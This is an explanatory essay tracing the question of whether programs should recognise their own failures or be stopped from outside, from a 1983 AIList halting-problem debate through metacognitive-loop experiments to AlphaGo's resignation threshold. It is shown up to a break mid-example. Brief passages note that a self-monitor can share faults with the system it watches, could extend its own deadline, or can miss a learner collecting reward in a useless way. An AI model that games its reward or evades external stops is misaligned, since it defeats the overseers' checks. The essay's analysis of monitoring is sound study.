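# Should AI systems recognise when they are failing, or is it enough to stop them from outside?

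## How the question arose and the terms it needs

A computer program working towards a goal can get into a state from which it will never reach that goal, and keep running. It may repeat the same few steps forever, fill its memory, or search for an answer where none exists. Something must then stop the program or change its course. A person or a second program that monitors the first can do this from outside, or engineers can build the program to track its own progress and change course without help. Engineers have long relied on the outside method, which is simple and often good enough. An old question in artificial intelligence is whether it is good enough for programs that learn, alter themselves and act with no person at hand. One of the plainest early statements of this question dates from October 1983.

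A *losing situation* is a state from which a system, if it continues as it is, will not reach its goal without unacceptable harm or use of resources. An *infinite loop*, in which a program repeats the same steps without end, is one kind of losing situation. A *runaway process* is a program that keeps running, spending or acting after it has stopped doing anything useful. *External oversight* means that people or separate mechanisms watch a system and can interrupt it without its cooperation. *Self-monitoring* means that a system tracks its own progress and errors. An *agent* is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal.

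### A question on a mailing list

AIList was an electronic mailing list on artificial intelligence. Its moderator, Kenneth Laws of the research institute SRI in California, compiled contributions into numbered issues and sent them, often several times a week, to universities, companies and government laboratories. Through October the AIList Digest (1983) carried a rambling discussion headed "the Halting problem", in which people argued about emotions, souls and whether human minds can get caught in loops. On 27 October Stan Shebs, at the University of Utah, tried to return it to what he took to be the original question.

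Shebs asked how a learning program, or any other program that modifies itself, can "know when it's stuck in a losing situation." With an ordinary program, the programmer can be careful or, Shebs added jokingly, prove the program correct. This is harder with a program that changes as it runs, because the code that gets stuck may be code that no programmer has looked at.

The best answers Shebs had seen came from the design of operating systems, which share out a computer among its other programs. An operating system can kill a stuck process or lower its priority. Shebs called this "workable, but unsatisfactory", because the program can only guess that it has created the conditions for an infinite loop. He did not elaborate, but the complaint makes sense for a program that learns. Suppose the program has taught itself a bad rule that sends it round in circles. Killing the process ends that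 run and protects the computer, but it doesn't show which rule was at fault, and the bad rule may still be in the program's store when someone restarts it.

He had met the problem in practice while adding a learning capability to his parser (a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences). He had avoided loops there by taking great care over rules that expanded a sentence. If every rule replaces some symbols with fewer symbols, a sentence of n words allows at most n − 1 replacements, so the parser has to stop. A single rule that lengthens the sentence removes that guarantee. In his next project, a language for representing knowledge, he saw no similar way to avoid loops.

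### What the halting problem forbids

The obvious remedy is an infinite-loop detector, a program that reports which other programs will never stop. The halting problem means that no detector can do this correctly for every program. Shebs passed on a story from Ted Jardine of Boeing about a company that once tried to write a fully general one, and he thought the attempt ludicrous for that reason.

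The halting problem asks for a single procedure that can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. No such procedure exists, and the proof is short. Robert Frederking of Carnegie-Mellon University had given a version of it in the AIList Digest of 11 October, crediting it, with an "I believe", to Jon Bentley. Spelled out a little more fully, it goes like this:

1. Suppose that someone has written a program H. Given the text of any program and any input, H always returns, after a finite time, the correct answer to whether that program stops on that input.
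2. Use H to write another program, D. Given the text of a program, D calls H to find out whether that program stops when its input is its own text. If H returns "yes", D prints "rats" for ever. If H returns "no", D stops.
3. Run D on its own text. If H returns "yes, D stops", D runs for ever. If H returns "no, D runs for ever", D stops.

H is wrong in both cases, so there is no H.

The proof rules out only an H that gives a definite and correct answer for every program, including one built out of H to contradict it. A detector that may also return "don't know" escapes the contradiction, because it can give that answer about D without being wrong. It can still be correct about all programs that contain no loops, all programs whose loops run a fixed number of times, and Shebs's parser so long as every rule shortens the sentence. Frederking similarly argued that plenty of programs always halt,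 and that a mind that built only such programs would be safe. He concluded that the theorem had little to do with AI.

Shebs also accepted a partial solution, since his program would only have to analyse itself and its own subprograms. This led him to ask whether a program of length n can detect infinite loops in every program of length n or less. He did not know the answer, but the proof above nearly settles it. D consists of H plus a few extra lines. If H has length n and the extra lines have length c, then H must fail on some program of length n + c. A detector therefore cannot be right about all programs even slightly longer than itself, and a learning program that contains its own detector is longer than that detector. Whether the limit applies at exactly n depends on details of the programming language.

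A program that acts on predictions about itself can make those predictions false. If its built-in detector returns "this program will loop" and the program stops as a result, the prediction turns out to be false even though it did what the designer wanted. The definition of a losing situation allows for this with the words "if it goes on as it is". The program needs a forecast of where its present course leads, and it can then change that course.

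Another way out is to let the program learn only things that cannot cause endless recursion or circularity, as a contributor who signed himself Fred proposed in the AIList Digest (1983) of 1 November. He cited Purr Puss, a learning system from New Zealand, as one that had no such trouble. Fred admitted that the restriction makes a program less general, but he thought this acceptable until people knew more about learning. The idea presumably appealed less to Shebs, since he had already been careful about rules once and now had a project where that kind of care would not be enough.

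### Machines with finitely many states

The theorem is about idealised computers with unlimited memory. Real computers have limited memory, and Bob Warfield of Rice University based a solution on that fact in the AIList Digest. Any program on a real machine behaves like a *finite automaton*, a device with a fixed number of states and a rule that sets the next state from the present state and the input. If the machine has N states and has run on its own for N steps without stopping, it must have been in some state twice. It will then repeat the same steps for ever. A computer can therefore always work out whether such a machine will halt. The argument even covers programs that modify themselves, because the program's changing text is stored in memory as part of the machine's state.

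Warfield proposed to analyse the program this way in advance, find the inputs that would send it into a loop, and build a smaller automaton that recognises them. The learning program would run this recogniser alongside itself, or one step ahead, and act when such an input came up.

Fernando Pereira of SRI had made the finite-state point three weeks earlier, in the AIList Digest of 11 October, and had drawn a more dismissive conclusion. He wrote that if minds are finite devices like existing computers, there is no halting problem for them and the whole discussion is vacuous.

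The guarantee that a program will either stop or repeat itself within N steps is mathematically correct, but it is of little use to a programmer because N is so large. Warfield himself granted that the observation is not usually productive. A machine with b bits of memory has 2^b possible states. With 100 bits it has about 10^30, and a computer taking a billion steps a second would need about 40 trillion years to pass through them all. For a megabyte of memory, the number of states has about two and a half million digits.

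A less demanding method is to watch the program as it runs and report a loop when a state comes up for the second time. Shebs had considered this two days before Warfield wrote, and had rejected it for the case where a program has to watch itself. The program would need extra storage for its past states, so it would no longer be the program it had set out to analyse. The objection is sound, though detecting a loop doesn't require storing a full history. A standard technique is to run two copies, one at twice the speed of the other, and compare their states. If the program is in a loop, the fast copy will eventually catch up with the slow one. This still takes room for two states at a time, so a program that used it to watch itself would still have to grow.

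A worse problem than storage is that many stuck programs never repeat a state, so watching for exact repeats misses them. A learner that keeps adding useless rules enters a new state with every rule until it runs out of memory, and a program that loops while counting its steps enters a new state with every count. Rene Bach came to a similar problem by considering how a reader notices having read the same line before, in a message written from Stanford at the end of December and carried in the AIList Digest (1984) of 4 January. He thought a computer could do likewise if it remembered its path and checked at each step whether it had already followed that path. He left open how to detect a repeat of the same *idea* in different words.

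### Progress against resources

Calton Pu, writing from the University of Washington, thought the discussion had focused on the wrong thing. In his message, which Laws published with Warfield's in the AIList Digest of 1 November, he recast Shebs's question as one about the allocation and use of resources. A program that will find its solution after a thousand years is not in a loop, so a perfect loop detector would not flag it, but nobody would let it run. "Looping is just one of the losing situations," Pu wrote. He thought a program should be able to detect that it is in such a situation whenever a solution is out of reach in practice, whether or not one exists in principle.

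Pu divided the decision to give up into measuring progress and monitoring what the program has consumed. He said that only the monitoring involves anything like operating-system design. This explains fairly well why the answers Shebs had seen did not satisfy him. An operating system can measure time and memory use, but not whether the parser is closer to parsing the sentence. Somebody has to supply a *progress measure* for that, a quantity that shows whether effort is bringing the goal nearer. Pu closed by saying he would like to know whether Shebs's parser knew it was making progress.

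Others had had similar ideas. Tom Portegys of Bell Labs had written in the AIList Digest of 6 October that an intelligent entity needs a mechanism for telling whether its efforts are making progress. In August, a contributor called Jay had included in his definition of intelligence the ability to act, to classify the results as better, the same or worse, and to change future actions accordingly. Pu added that a better result is not enough if the improvement is tiny and takes a lot of resources.

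His answer leaves out where the progress measure would come from. A parser could reasonably count the words it has not yet fitted into a structure, although even that count can mislead, since a parser may have to undo half its work to get the sentence right. For a program that is learning something new, the goal may be too vague for any such count. Programs that modify themselves have a further problem, because they can also modify the part that measures progress. A *shared error* is a fault that spoils both a system's actions and its own judgement of them. For example, if a learning program comes to treat every new rule as an achievement, it will keep adding rules forever while its own measure shows excellent progress.

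Pu wrote that the program needs self-awareness only to the extent that it must monitor itself and know whether it is making progress, given what it consumes. This was a less demanding sense of a word that the list had been struggling with for weeks. Michael Condict of New York University, writing in the AIList Digest of 12 October, used self-awareness to mean the inner experience of being somebody, the one thing a person cannot doubt in his own case. M. Massimilla held that it arises when a creature that can model the world also models itself. Frederking distinguished the experience, which he called "awareness", from "self-reference", an information-processing system's ability to deal with representations of itself, and he believed that no outside evidence could settle whether a system has the experience. Another contributor, in the same issue as Pu, used self-awareness, consciousness and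 soul as synonyms and attributed a very small amount of it to plants.

Shebs's question needs none of the richer senses. A parser that compares the number of steps it has taken with the number of words it has placed is monitoring itself, whether or not it feels anything. The contributor closest to this engineering sense was Marcel Schoppers of the University of Illinois. In the AIList Digest of 3 October, he suggested talking about self-observation, by which he meant building models to explain the traces left by earlier thoughts. He noticed that a system that kept all its traces, and the traces of analysing those traces, would soon fill its memory, the same storage problem Shebs ran into, so it might be worth building in forgetting deliberately.

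### The case for interruption

Plain interruption still has advantages. Its most common form is the *timeout*, a time limit after which a separate mechanism stops a process, whatever it is doing. A timeout requires no understanding of the program and no measure of its progress. The halting problem is no obstacle, because a timeout doesn't try to predict whether the process will finish. The clock is also separate from the process, so a fault in the process cannot easily affect it.

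David Rogers, at Stanford, relied on such a mechanism in the AIList Digest of 26 October. He was arguing for systems made of many small processes that run side by side and affect one another, and remarked in passing that such systems can easily avoid infinite loops because a process interrupts if too much time is taken. These interrupts come from outside the stuck process but from within the system, so they are not external oversight of the whole. Portegys's example works in the same way. A person lost in fruitless thought eventually gets hungry, and thinking does not make the hunger go away. Hunger can interrupt the train of thought because it does not depend on it.

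People often need something outside them to break a loop. Paul Milazzo of Rice University joked that anyone who thinks the human mind can't loop has never watched people play Rogue, a computer game of the time. He described players striking keys for hours, with no thought of work, food or sleep, until a girlfriend, a boyfriend or a system crash interrupted them.

Bach took the opposite view in the AIList Digest. He thought that loop detection is part of memorising, which is itself an integral part of reasoning, and not a separate process that monitors reasoning from above. A detector built into the reasoning has access to all the information the reasoning has, including the program's goal and its earlier attempts, but it is exposed to the same faults. An external timer is immune to those faults but has almost none of that information. How much does the missing information limit its usefulness?

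### Stuck or slow

Suppose that one in ten runs of a program gets stuck and never finishes. The others finish after random times that follow an exponential distribution with a mean of ten minutes, so a working run is equally likely to finish in the next minute however long it has already taken. The chance that a working run is still going after t minutes is e^(−t/10).

Out of 1,000 runs, 100 are stuck and 900 are working. After ten minutes of silence, about 331 of the working runs are still going, along with all the stuck ones, so the chance that a silent run is stuck is 100 out of 431, or 23%. After thirty minutes, only 45 working runs remain, and the chance is 100 out of 145, or 69%. Silence is weak evidence that builds up slowly, and it takes about 54 minutes of it to be 96% sure that a run is stuck.

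Suppose someone also checks a fairly crude measure of progress every five minutes. Each check shows no progress 10% of the time if the program is working and 90% of the time if it is stuck. By the tenth minute, both checks will have shown no progress for about 3 of the 331 working runs (10% of 10%) and 81 of the 100 stuck ones (90% of 90%). The chance that a silent run with two such checks is stuck is therefore 81 out of roughly 84, or 96%. Without the progress measure, it would take another 44 minutes of waiting to be that sure.

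A detector, whether inside or outside the system, can make two kinds of error. A *false alarm* is a judgement that the system is failing when it would have succeeded, and a *missed failure* is a failure that the detector does not flag.

| Rule | Stuck runs stopped, out of 100 | Working runs stopped, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop every run still going at 10 minutes | 100 | 331 |
| Stop every run still going at 30 minutes | 100 | 45 |
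| Stop at 10 minutes only if both checks were blank | 81 | 3 |

The timeout stops every stuck run, but the shorter limit also kills working runs, and the longer one wastes twenty more minutes on every stuck run. The rule with checks leaves 19 stuck runs going at the tenth minute, though later checks will catch some of them, and it hardly ever kills a run that was doing well. A cautious designer would use checks to catch most failures early and a generous timeout to stop the rest.

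The harm done by a false alarm depends on what happens after the run is stopped. In this example, a working run has ten minutes to go on average, however long it has already taken. If the restarted run is independent of the first, it has a one-in-ten chance of getting stuck and otherwise also takes ten minutes on average, so a false alarm does fairly little harm. But a deterministic program that restarts from the same point with the same input will do exactly what it did before, and stopping a program that has been learning for a week may lose everything it learned.

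The 96% figure also depends on assumptions that may not hold. One is that the two checks are independent. If a working program has a long preparatory phase with no visible results, a first check that shows nothing makes it likely that the second will show nothing too. In the extreme case, where the second check always repeats the first, the figure is 73%. The calculation also requires knowing how often runs get stuck and how long good ones take. Past runs provide this information for a stable program, but they may not describe a program that has since modified itself.

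The gain depends most on the measure behaving differently in the two cases. If a stuck program shows progress as often as a working one, two blank checks occur in 1% of the stuck runs and 1% of the working ones, so the chance of being stuck is still 23% and the checks have added nothing. A shared error has this effect. The learner that counts its useless rules as achievements is worse, since its checks would show progress more often when it was stuck. The danger is greatest where the measure is a *self-report*, a system's own statement about its success, failure or conduct. Pereira had remarked in the AIList Digest of 2 September, during a quarrel about language programs, that a conversation partner, man or machine, often does better to say "I don't understand" than to go on saying yes and get everything wrong. The remark is fair, but a self-report is useful only if the program says "I don't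 understand" more often when it doesn't understand than when it does.

### Keeping pace with the world

The parser's 44-minute delay used up some machine time on a shared computer. A separate argument, which ran on the list at the same time as Shebs's, is relevant to how long people can wait when a delay does more harm. Somebody at MIT had asked whether a program could be both slow and super-intelligent.

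Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, argued in the AIList Digest of 28 October that intelligence exists for survival and has to be fast enough to keep up with the world in real time. He said a program in shielded, essentially benevolent surroundings would develop a different kind of intelligence from one that had to work under pressure in a faster-changing world. A contributor named Lathrop objected that humans would then stop being intelligent on the day somebody built a faster machine, even though they hadn't changed. Another contributor pointed out that some problems can wait, and that nobody would mind if a computer took a month to decide where Boston should put its next bridge or tunnel, as long as it came back with a good answer and the reasons for it.

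Whether a program runs in a shielded place matters more to the question of when it should give up than how intelligence is defined. The bridge program can have a timeout of several weeks, and it does little harm if the people running it find out late that it was stuck. A program that has to act while things change around it doesn't have that much time. Three days after Hofstadter, Don Perlis, who later did research on programs that notice their own failures, proposed regarding intelligence as effectiveness in coping with the environment. He described a supposedly brilliant algorithm that could in principle decide what to do about an impending disaster, but the disaster destroys it long before it recognises that there is one.

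The same goes for a failure detector, inside or outside the system. If it correctly identifies a failure only after the damage is done, it has in practice missed it. Stopping a system too quickly is also risky, unless the system is in a *safe state*, one in which it can be left stopped without further harm. The operating systems that Shebs's correspondents had in mind could be stopped safely, since a stopped parser harms nobody. But stopping a program that is holding a valve shut, or that has carried out three of five steps that only make sense together, may do more damage than letting it run.

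## The metacognitive loop: a program that notices its own failures

Don Perlis, who had imagined the brilliant algorithm that a disaster destroys before it recognises the danger, went on to design programs that track their own reasoning as it happens. In 2005 he and Michael Anderson, both at the University of Maryland, published *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement*, the fullest early attempt at what Shebs had asked for. They called brittleness arguably the most important problem in AI, meaning that a system built for a specific task can fail completely when conditions move even slightly outside those its designers planned for.

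*The metacognitive loop I* (Anderson, Oates and colleagues, 2006) gives two examples of machines that did not recognise they were failing. A vehicle in the Grand Challenge, a driverless vehicle contest run by the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, kept trying to drive through a fence that its sensors could not detect. Somebody had to shut it down before it burned out its motors. In the second example, mission control told a satellite to turn and examine a distant star but left out the command to turn back. The turn also pointed the satellite's dish away from Earth, so no further command could reach it. Outside intervention saved the vehicle's motors but could not help the satellite, even though the people on the ground knew what it needed to do. A satellite that expected frequent contact with Earth might have detected the loss of contact and turned back.

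People spot such failures easily because they know what the machine is supposed to be doing. In *The Role of Metacognition in Robust AI Systems*, Schmill, Oates and colleagues say the machine misses them because, unlike its human observers, it has no explicit expectations about its own behaviour. Anderson and Perlis proposed giving the machine such expectations.

### Note, assess, guide

They called the mechanism the *metacognitive loop* (metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking). The loop is a module that oversees the parts of a system that reason, learn and act, and it works in three steps.

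The module first *notes* an anomaly, any mismatch between what the system expected and what it observed. It then *assesses* the anomaly by comparing it with a stored list of types, each with a list of possible repairs. Next it chooses a repair and *guides* it into place, which may mean changing a single belief or retraining a whole component. It monitors the repair and tries something else if it doesn't work. If the anomaly matches no known type, the module falls back on general-purpose responses, such as asking for help, using trial and error, or giving up.

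Anderson and Perlis illustrated this with the example of someone waiting in a restaurant for a friend who is due at noon. At noon the expectation becomes a belief that the friend is there, which contradicts what the person sees. The contradiction is the anomaly, its type is "missed appointment", and the first repair on the list is to phone.

Ordinary logic handles contradictions badly because any statement follows from one. Anderson and Perlis therefore used *active logic*, in which each inference takes one time step and the program's beliefs include only what it has concluded so far. If P and not-P are both in its memory at step i, a rule adds a record of the conflict at step i + 1. The program can then stop using either until it has worked out which to trust.

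The halting problem is no obstacle here either, because the module only looks back at what the program has concluded so far, which takes little more than a search of memory. The module can also treat going long enough without progress on a goal as an anomaly. This is a timeout set for a particular goal by a module that has some information about its progress.

### The grid-world experiment

Anderson and colleagues tested the idea on *reinforcement learners*, programs that receive numerical rewards and adjust their behaviour to collect more. Each learner moved one square at a time around an 8 × 8 grid. Two opposite corners held rewards, and after collecting one, the learner restarted from a random empty square.

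The basic method was Q-learning. The learner keeps a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each square s, estimating the reward that the action leads to, with later rewards counting for less. After each move it updates the number:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, and max Q(s′, b) is the value of the best action b in the next square, s′. The learning rate α was 0.5 and the discount γ was 0.9. The learner took the action with the highest value on 95% of turns and a random action on the other 5%.

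After 10,000 turns, enough to learn a very good policy, the experimenters abruptly changed the rewards and let the learner continue for another 10,000. They tried 22 different changes, with 20 runs of each. In the mildest, the rewards in the two corners changed from 19 and 21 to 21 and 19, and the old policy was still right in every square. In the most severe, the reward in one corner changed from 10 to −10, and the reward in the other changed from −10 to 10.

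Q-learning adapts to such a reversal, but slowly. Leaving later rewards aside, one visit to the bad corner lowers the value of stepping into it from 10 to 0, since 10 + 0.5 × (−10 − 10) = 0. The squares further away still have their old values, so the learner keeps heading towards it. It also avoids the corner that has become good. Even from the next square, it steps in only by chance, about once in 80 turns (5% of turns are random, and one of the four directions leads in). The standard learner did worse after bigger changes. A timeout would not have helped, because this learner never stops moving and was never meant to finish.

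The experimenters then added several versions of the loop. The "simple" version threw away everything it had learned and started over after missing the expected reward three times in a row. The "sensitive" version also counted it as an anomaly if a reward took three times as long as expected, or if average reward fell to 85% of the expected level. Two others used the sensitive detector but responded more mildly, exploring the grid again by making 80% of their moves at random for a while.

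The "sophisticated" version scored each anomaly by seriousness. A reward that changed from good to bad scored up to 4 points, a long wait scored 2, and a small change in value scored 1. After three anomalies it added up the points. If the total was more than seven, it relearned from scratch; otherwise it explored more for 2,000 turns. Three bad surprises at a formerly good corner could therefore trigger relearning, while three long waits led only to more exploration.

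The experimenters measured performance as a share of the best average reward theoretically possible:

| Learner | Response to three anomalies | All turns after the change | Last 2,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 0.530 | 0.60 |
| Simple | Relearn from scratch | 0.545 | not given |
| Sensitive | Relearn from scratch | 0.546 | 0.64 |
| Steady exploration | 80% random moves for 2,000 turns | 0.510 | 0.70 |
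| Decaying exploration | 80% random moves, falling to 5% over 2,000 turns | 0.526 | 0.66 |
| Sophisticated | Relearn or explore, depending on the points | 0.567 | not given |

The best version beats the standard learner by an average of 0.037, or about 7%, with a large gain after severe changes and almost none after mild ones. The ranking also depends on the period measured. Steady exploration came last over the whole period but first among the four learners with a figure for the final stretch, because exploring lowered its performance early on and was improving it by the end.

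Relearning from scratch was clearly wrong when the rewards of 19 and 21 swapped corners. The simple learner correctly detected that the rewards had changed, but it discarded a policy that was still right everywhere and did significantly worse than the standard learner until it had relearned it. The sensitive learner also overreacted to minor problems, going through three or four policies in some runs. Anderson and colleagues express the trade-off as a formula in which the loop improves performance when D × V > F × I, where D is the number of real changes detected, V the average gain from responding to one, F the number of false alarms and I the average loss from each. A drastic response makes I large, so it needs a detector that rarely raises false alarms.

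The opposite mistake also occurred after some severe reversals, when the sophisticated learner only explored but should have started over. Its old policy kept it away from the corner that had changed most, so it had little evidence of how much had changed. The policy that needed correcting therefore also limited what the monitor could detect, which is a mild case of the shared error described earlier.

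This is decent evidence that a crude monitor can help and that the response should fit the problem. It is weaker evidence for the particular thresholds. The experimenters designed the later versions after seeing how the earlier ones failed on the same 22 changes, and they report no test of the final version on new changes. Monitoring is also easy in the grid, because the reward signal already provides the progress measure that Calton Pu wanted for Shebs's parser.

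### A program that asks what a word means

Anderson and Perlis also described ALFRED, a dialogue system that took typed orders for moving trains. Its problems usually came from a missing piece of knowledge that blocked all progress, so it could not carry on and adapt gradually. If a user asked to send "the Metro" to Boston, an earlier system could only reply that it could not process the request. ALFRED identified "Metro" as an unknown word and asked what it meant. Once the user explained that it was another name for the Metroliner, ALFRED carried out the order.

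Another program from the same research handled a user's correction. The user asked it to send the Boston train to New York, it picked one of several trains in Boston, and the user said no and repeated the order word for word. The original program, TRAINS-96, would have sent the same train again. The enhanced version treated the repeated order as a contradiction, inferred that it had probably picked the wrong train, and chose a different one. If there was no other train, it asked for the train's name.

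ALFRED could also move on to another repair when one failed. If the user did not answer a question in the expected time, ALFRED repeated the question. If there was still no reply, it asked whether everything was all right, and after that it stopped expecting an answer. Without that last step, it could have kept repeating its question to a user who had left. Anderson and Perlis support these claims with worked examples but give no success rates, so it is hard to tell how often ALFRED asked the right question or interrupted unnecessarily.

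### Whether this is self-awareness

Anderson and Perlis wrote that AI researchers should be creating "self-aware, self-guided learners". How ambitious that goal is depends on what self-awareness means. John McCarthy of Stanford, one of the founders of the field, had set a modest standard in *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995). He wrote that, for a program, being conscious of itself means having certain kinds of facts about its own mental processes and state of mind. By that standard the grid learner is slightly self-aware, since it stores facts about how well it is performing.

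McCarthy (2004), in *Notes on Self-Awareness*, listed many more things that a machine might usefully know about itself, including which skills it has and lacks, what it is currently doing, what it intends, and whether two of its goals are incompatible. He did not think a machine should copy human self-awareness, many aspects of which he regarded as "bugs". A program could observe itself far more fully than a person can, because its designers can make all of its memory readable to it.

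One of McCarthy's examples is almost exactly Shebs's problem. He wanted SNARK, a theorem-proving program by Mark Stickel, to observe that it was slow because it kept proving equivalent lemmas. He imagined a supervising program that looks through the prover's intermediate results and, if too many are redundant, restarts it with a rule against generating sentences of that form. This answers Shebs's objection to killing a process, because the restarted program no longer makes the same mistake. McCarthy thought the hardware needed little more than a clock interrupt, which lets one program interrupt another at set times. He expected the software to be much harder and said the existing uses he knew of were all trivial.

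ALFRED covers more of McCarthy's list than the grid learner because it can represent the fact that it does not know a particular word, though neither system covers much of the rest. McCarthy also wrote a formula for a machine that knows it might not be aware of a low battery, perhaps because a sensor is broken. The sophisticated grid learner could also have used this kind of knowledge. If it had been able to represent that it never visited one corner, it could have treated its own assessment as unreliable and gone to look. Anderson and colleagues suggested something close to this, a search that would force the learner into squares its policy avoids.

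DARPA held a workshop on self-aware computer systems in Washington on 27 and 28 April 2004, and Anderson co-wrote the report on it. Amir, Anderson and Chaudhri (2007) wrote in *Report on DARPA workshop on self aware computer systems* that the field was only beginning to understand what it means to be self-aware and what a self-aware system can do that others cannot.

Anderson and Oates (2007) give a narrower definition, more useful here, in *A Review of Recent Research in Metareasoning and Metalearning*. A component X monitors and controls a component Y when information about Y's state flows to X and control flows back from X to Y. X and Y may be the same component. The definition doesn't require feeling, and every version of the loop in the grid experiment meets it. It also makes the distinction between self-monitoring and external oversight depend partly on where one draws the system's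 boundary. McCarthy's supervising program, for example, is outside the theorem prover but inside the larger program that contains them both. A monitor's ability to catch failures depends on what it can observe and which faults it shares with the component it monitors.

### The jet bridge at Madrid

The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks all such systems lack something. His Big Think essay, *Why AI gets stuck in infinite loops — but conscious minds don’t*, opens on a plane that has just landed at Madrid-Barajas airport. An automated jet bridge repeatedly approaches the aircraft, wavers and withdraws, until a worker arrives, sees the problem at once and solves it. Seth grants that a cleverer bridge could monitor its own performance. But he argues that the monitor would eventually fail too, as would a monitor of the monitor, and concludes that only an infinite stack of monitors would be safe.

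Seth's explanation of why people do better starts with time. An algorithm is a sequence of steps, and it stays the same whether a microsecond or a million years passes between them. A living body has to keep itself from falling apart from moment to moment, and this constant pressure forces it to attend to what matters and drop everything else. Seth ties conscious experience to the same drive to stay alive. He hypothesises that fully escaping infinite loops in an open-ended world takes a kind of intelligence that relies on consciousness.

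The point about algorithms is right, but it applies only to the abstract sequence of steps. A jet bridge is a machine with a clock, and its controller can use the time as an input, as active logic does at every step. A bridge that counted its failed approaches and called a worker after the third would have got the passengers off sooner, and nobody would think it was conscious. Seth concedes that layers of self-monitoring might be enough for a satisfactory jet bridge, so his claim concerns less predictable settings. There he holds machines to a stricter standard, because a machine must never get stuck, while people and other intelligent animals only have to find a way out "almost always".

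He makes that qualification because people do get stuck in repetition, for example after damage to the frontal lobes or in addiction. Seth counts these cases in his favour because he sees them as disturbances of normal function. Anderson and colleagues take frontal-lobe damage as a sign that the brain has specialised machinery for monitoring itself, since patients with such damage have trouble adjusting when, say, a word they had learned to apply to big things comes to refer to small ones. Their reading seems to fit better, because patients can be fully conscious and still unable to stop repeating themselves. That doesn't refute Seth, who claims only that consciousness may be necessary, but it suggests that consciousness without a working monitor is not enough. Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* covers the separate dispute over whether a computer could be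 conscious at all.

### Who supplies the expectations

A more practical objection is that the loop only shifts the designer's work to deciding what the system should expect. If the designers of the Grand Challenge vehicle had thought of checking for forward progress, they could have programmed a response to being stuck without a metacognitive loop.

Anderson and colleagues reply that a system's own performance is much easier to model than the world. A designer can't list the endless ways a vehicle can get stuck, but they all show up as a lack of forward progress. A single expectation of forward progress therefore covers fences, mud and obstacles that nobody has thought of. They make a similar claim about responses, as do Haidarian, Dinalankara and colleagues, who contend in *The Metacognitive Loop* that a finite set of strategies is enough to handle anomalies. A system that cannot diagnose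 its problem can still get into a safe state and call for help.

The reply is persuasive for failures that lower some measured quantity, but the designer still has to decide what to measure. The grid learners worked out how much reward to expect and how soon, but the experimenters had chosen those quantities, along with the thresholds and the points. The choice was not obvious in advance. Anderson and Perlis found that average reward per turn was not a particularly useful signal, while the time between rewards was extremely informative, and they listed what a system should expect of itself among their open questions.

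The loop also misses changes that don't affect performance. If a corner that the learner avoids becomes very valuable, the learner's reward stays the same. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A system that learns its expectations from recent experience could miss a gradual decline too, because it may come to expect less and less. The loop also cannot detect that the reward is a bad measure of what the designer wanted, because a learner that has found a useless way to collect points will meet all its expectations.

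### Who monitors the monitor

Seth's stack of monitors raises the other serious objection, which Anderson and Perlis had partly anticipated. They kept the monitor simple and fast so that it would not get stuck deliberating. They also made it the only part of the system that does not learn, so that bad learning elsewhere could not corrupt it. They found the idea of training the monitor intriguing but left it for later work.

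The module can still get stuck, for instance if each attempted repair produces a new anomaly that needs repairing. Their remedy was to have the module apply its test for lack of progress to its own efforts. If it goes long enough without progress on a goal, it has to abandon the goal, postpone it or seek help. Because one module checks both the system and itself, there is no need for an endless series of modules, each checking the one before.

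A finite series of monitors can never be perfect, but it can be good enough. If each monitor misses one failure in ten and the misses are independent, two monitors together miss 1% of failures and three miss 0.1%. But if a common fault, such as a broken sensor they all depend on, blinds every monitor in 2% of failures, the system will always miss at least 2%, however many monitors the designer adds. Extra monitors of the same kind therefore soon add little, and a check that works in a different way becomes more valuable.

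The self-check that Anderson and Perlis proposed is not independent in this sense, because the program's own logic can change how much time counts as "sufficient", depending on how important the goal is. They mention this as an advantage, and it is sensible when a hard problem deserves more time. But a module that wrongly rates a hopeless goal as very important could keep extending its own deadline. A separate timer that the module cannot reset would still stop it.

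## Go programs that resign lost games

A monitor is hard to evaluate when nobody can be certain whether the system it watches was failing. The board game Go removes much of that difficulty. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones, and one of them wins. A player who sees no hope of winning may resign. A program's position is losing if the program would lose by continuing to play as it does, so anyone can check its decision to resign by making it play on. Resigning is also safe because it leaves nothing half done, so Go tests whether a program can recognise failure without also testing whether it can stop safely.

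### How the programs estimate their chances

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Its successor AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned only from games against itself, and won 100 games to nil against the version that had played Lee. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) explains how AlphaGo Zero chooses its moves.

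A neural network takes the board position and returns a probability for each possible move and a value v between −1 (certain loss) and 1 (certain win). The estimated chance of winning is (1 + v)/2. Before each move the program runs a search, which in training consisted of 1,600 simulations. Each simulation steps forward from the current position, favouring moves that the network rates as likely and moves that have led to high values so far, until it reaches a new position for the network to evaluate. The value of a move is the average evaluation of the positions reached through it. In serious play the program picks the move that the search has visited most.

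AlphaGo Zero resigned when the values of the current position and the best available move both fell below a threshold. The original AlphaGo resigned when its estimated chance of winning fell below 10%, which corresponds to v = −0.8. The estimate serves as a measure of progress and requires no extra computation, because the program needs the same numbers to choose a move. AlphaGo Zero also had a timeout that ended any game after 722 moves, twice the number of points on the board.

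The network learns to make this estimate from the results of its training games. After each game, the training procedure adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)², where v is the estimate and z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if it lost. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million training games in its first three days.

### Measuring false alarms by playing on

Silver and colleagues let the program resign clearly lost training games to save computation. Once a game is resigned, however, there is no way to check whether the program could have won it. They therefore switched resignation off in 10% of the games and played those to the end. They used these games to set the resignation threshold automatically, keeping resignations from winnable games below 5%. They do not say what the 5% is a share of, but the natural reading is all resignations.

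Suppose, with invented figures, that the program plays 1,000 such games to the end, and someone then checks the recorded values to see when each threshold would have triggered a resignation. At one threshold, a player would have resigned in 900 games but went on to win 27 of them, an acceptable 3%. At a higher threshold, a player would have resigned in 940 games but went on to win 56 of them, or 6%, which is too high. The higher threshold would have shortened 40 more games but caused 29 more mistaken resignations.

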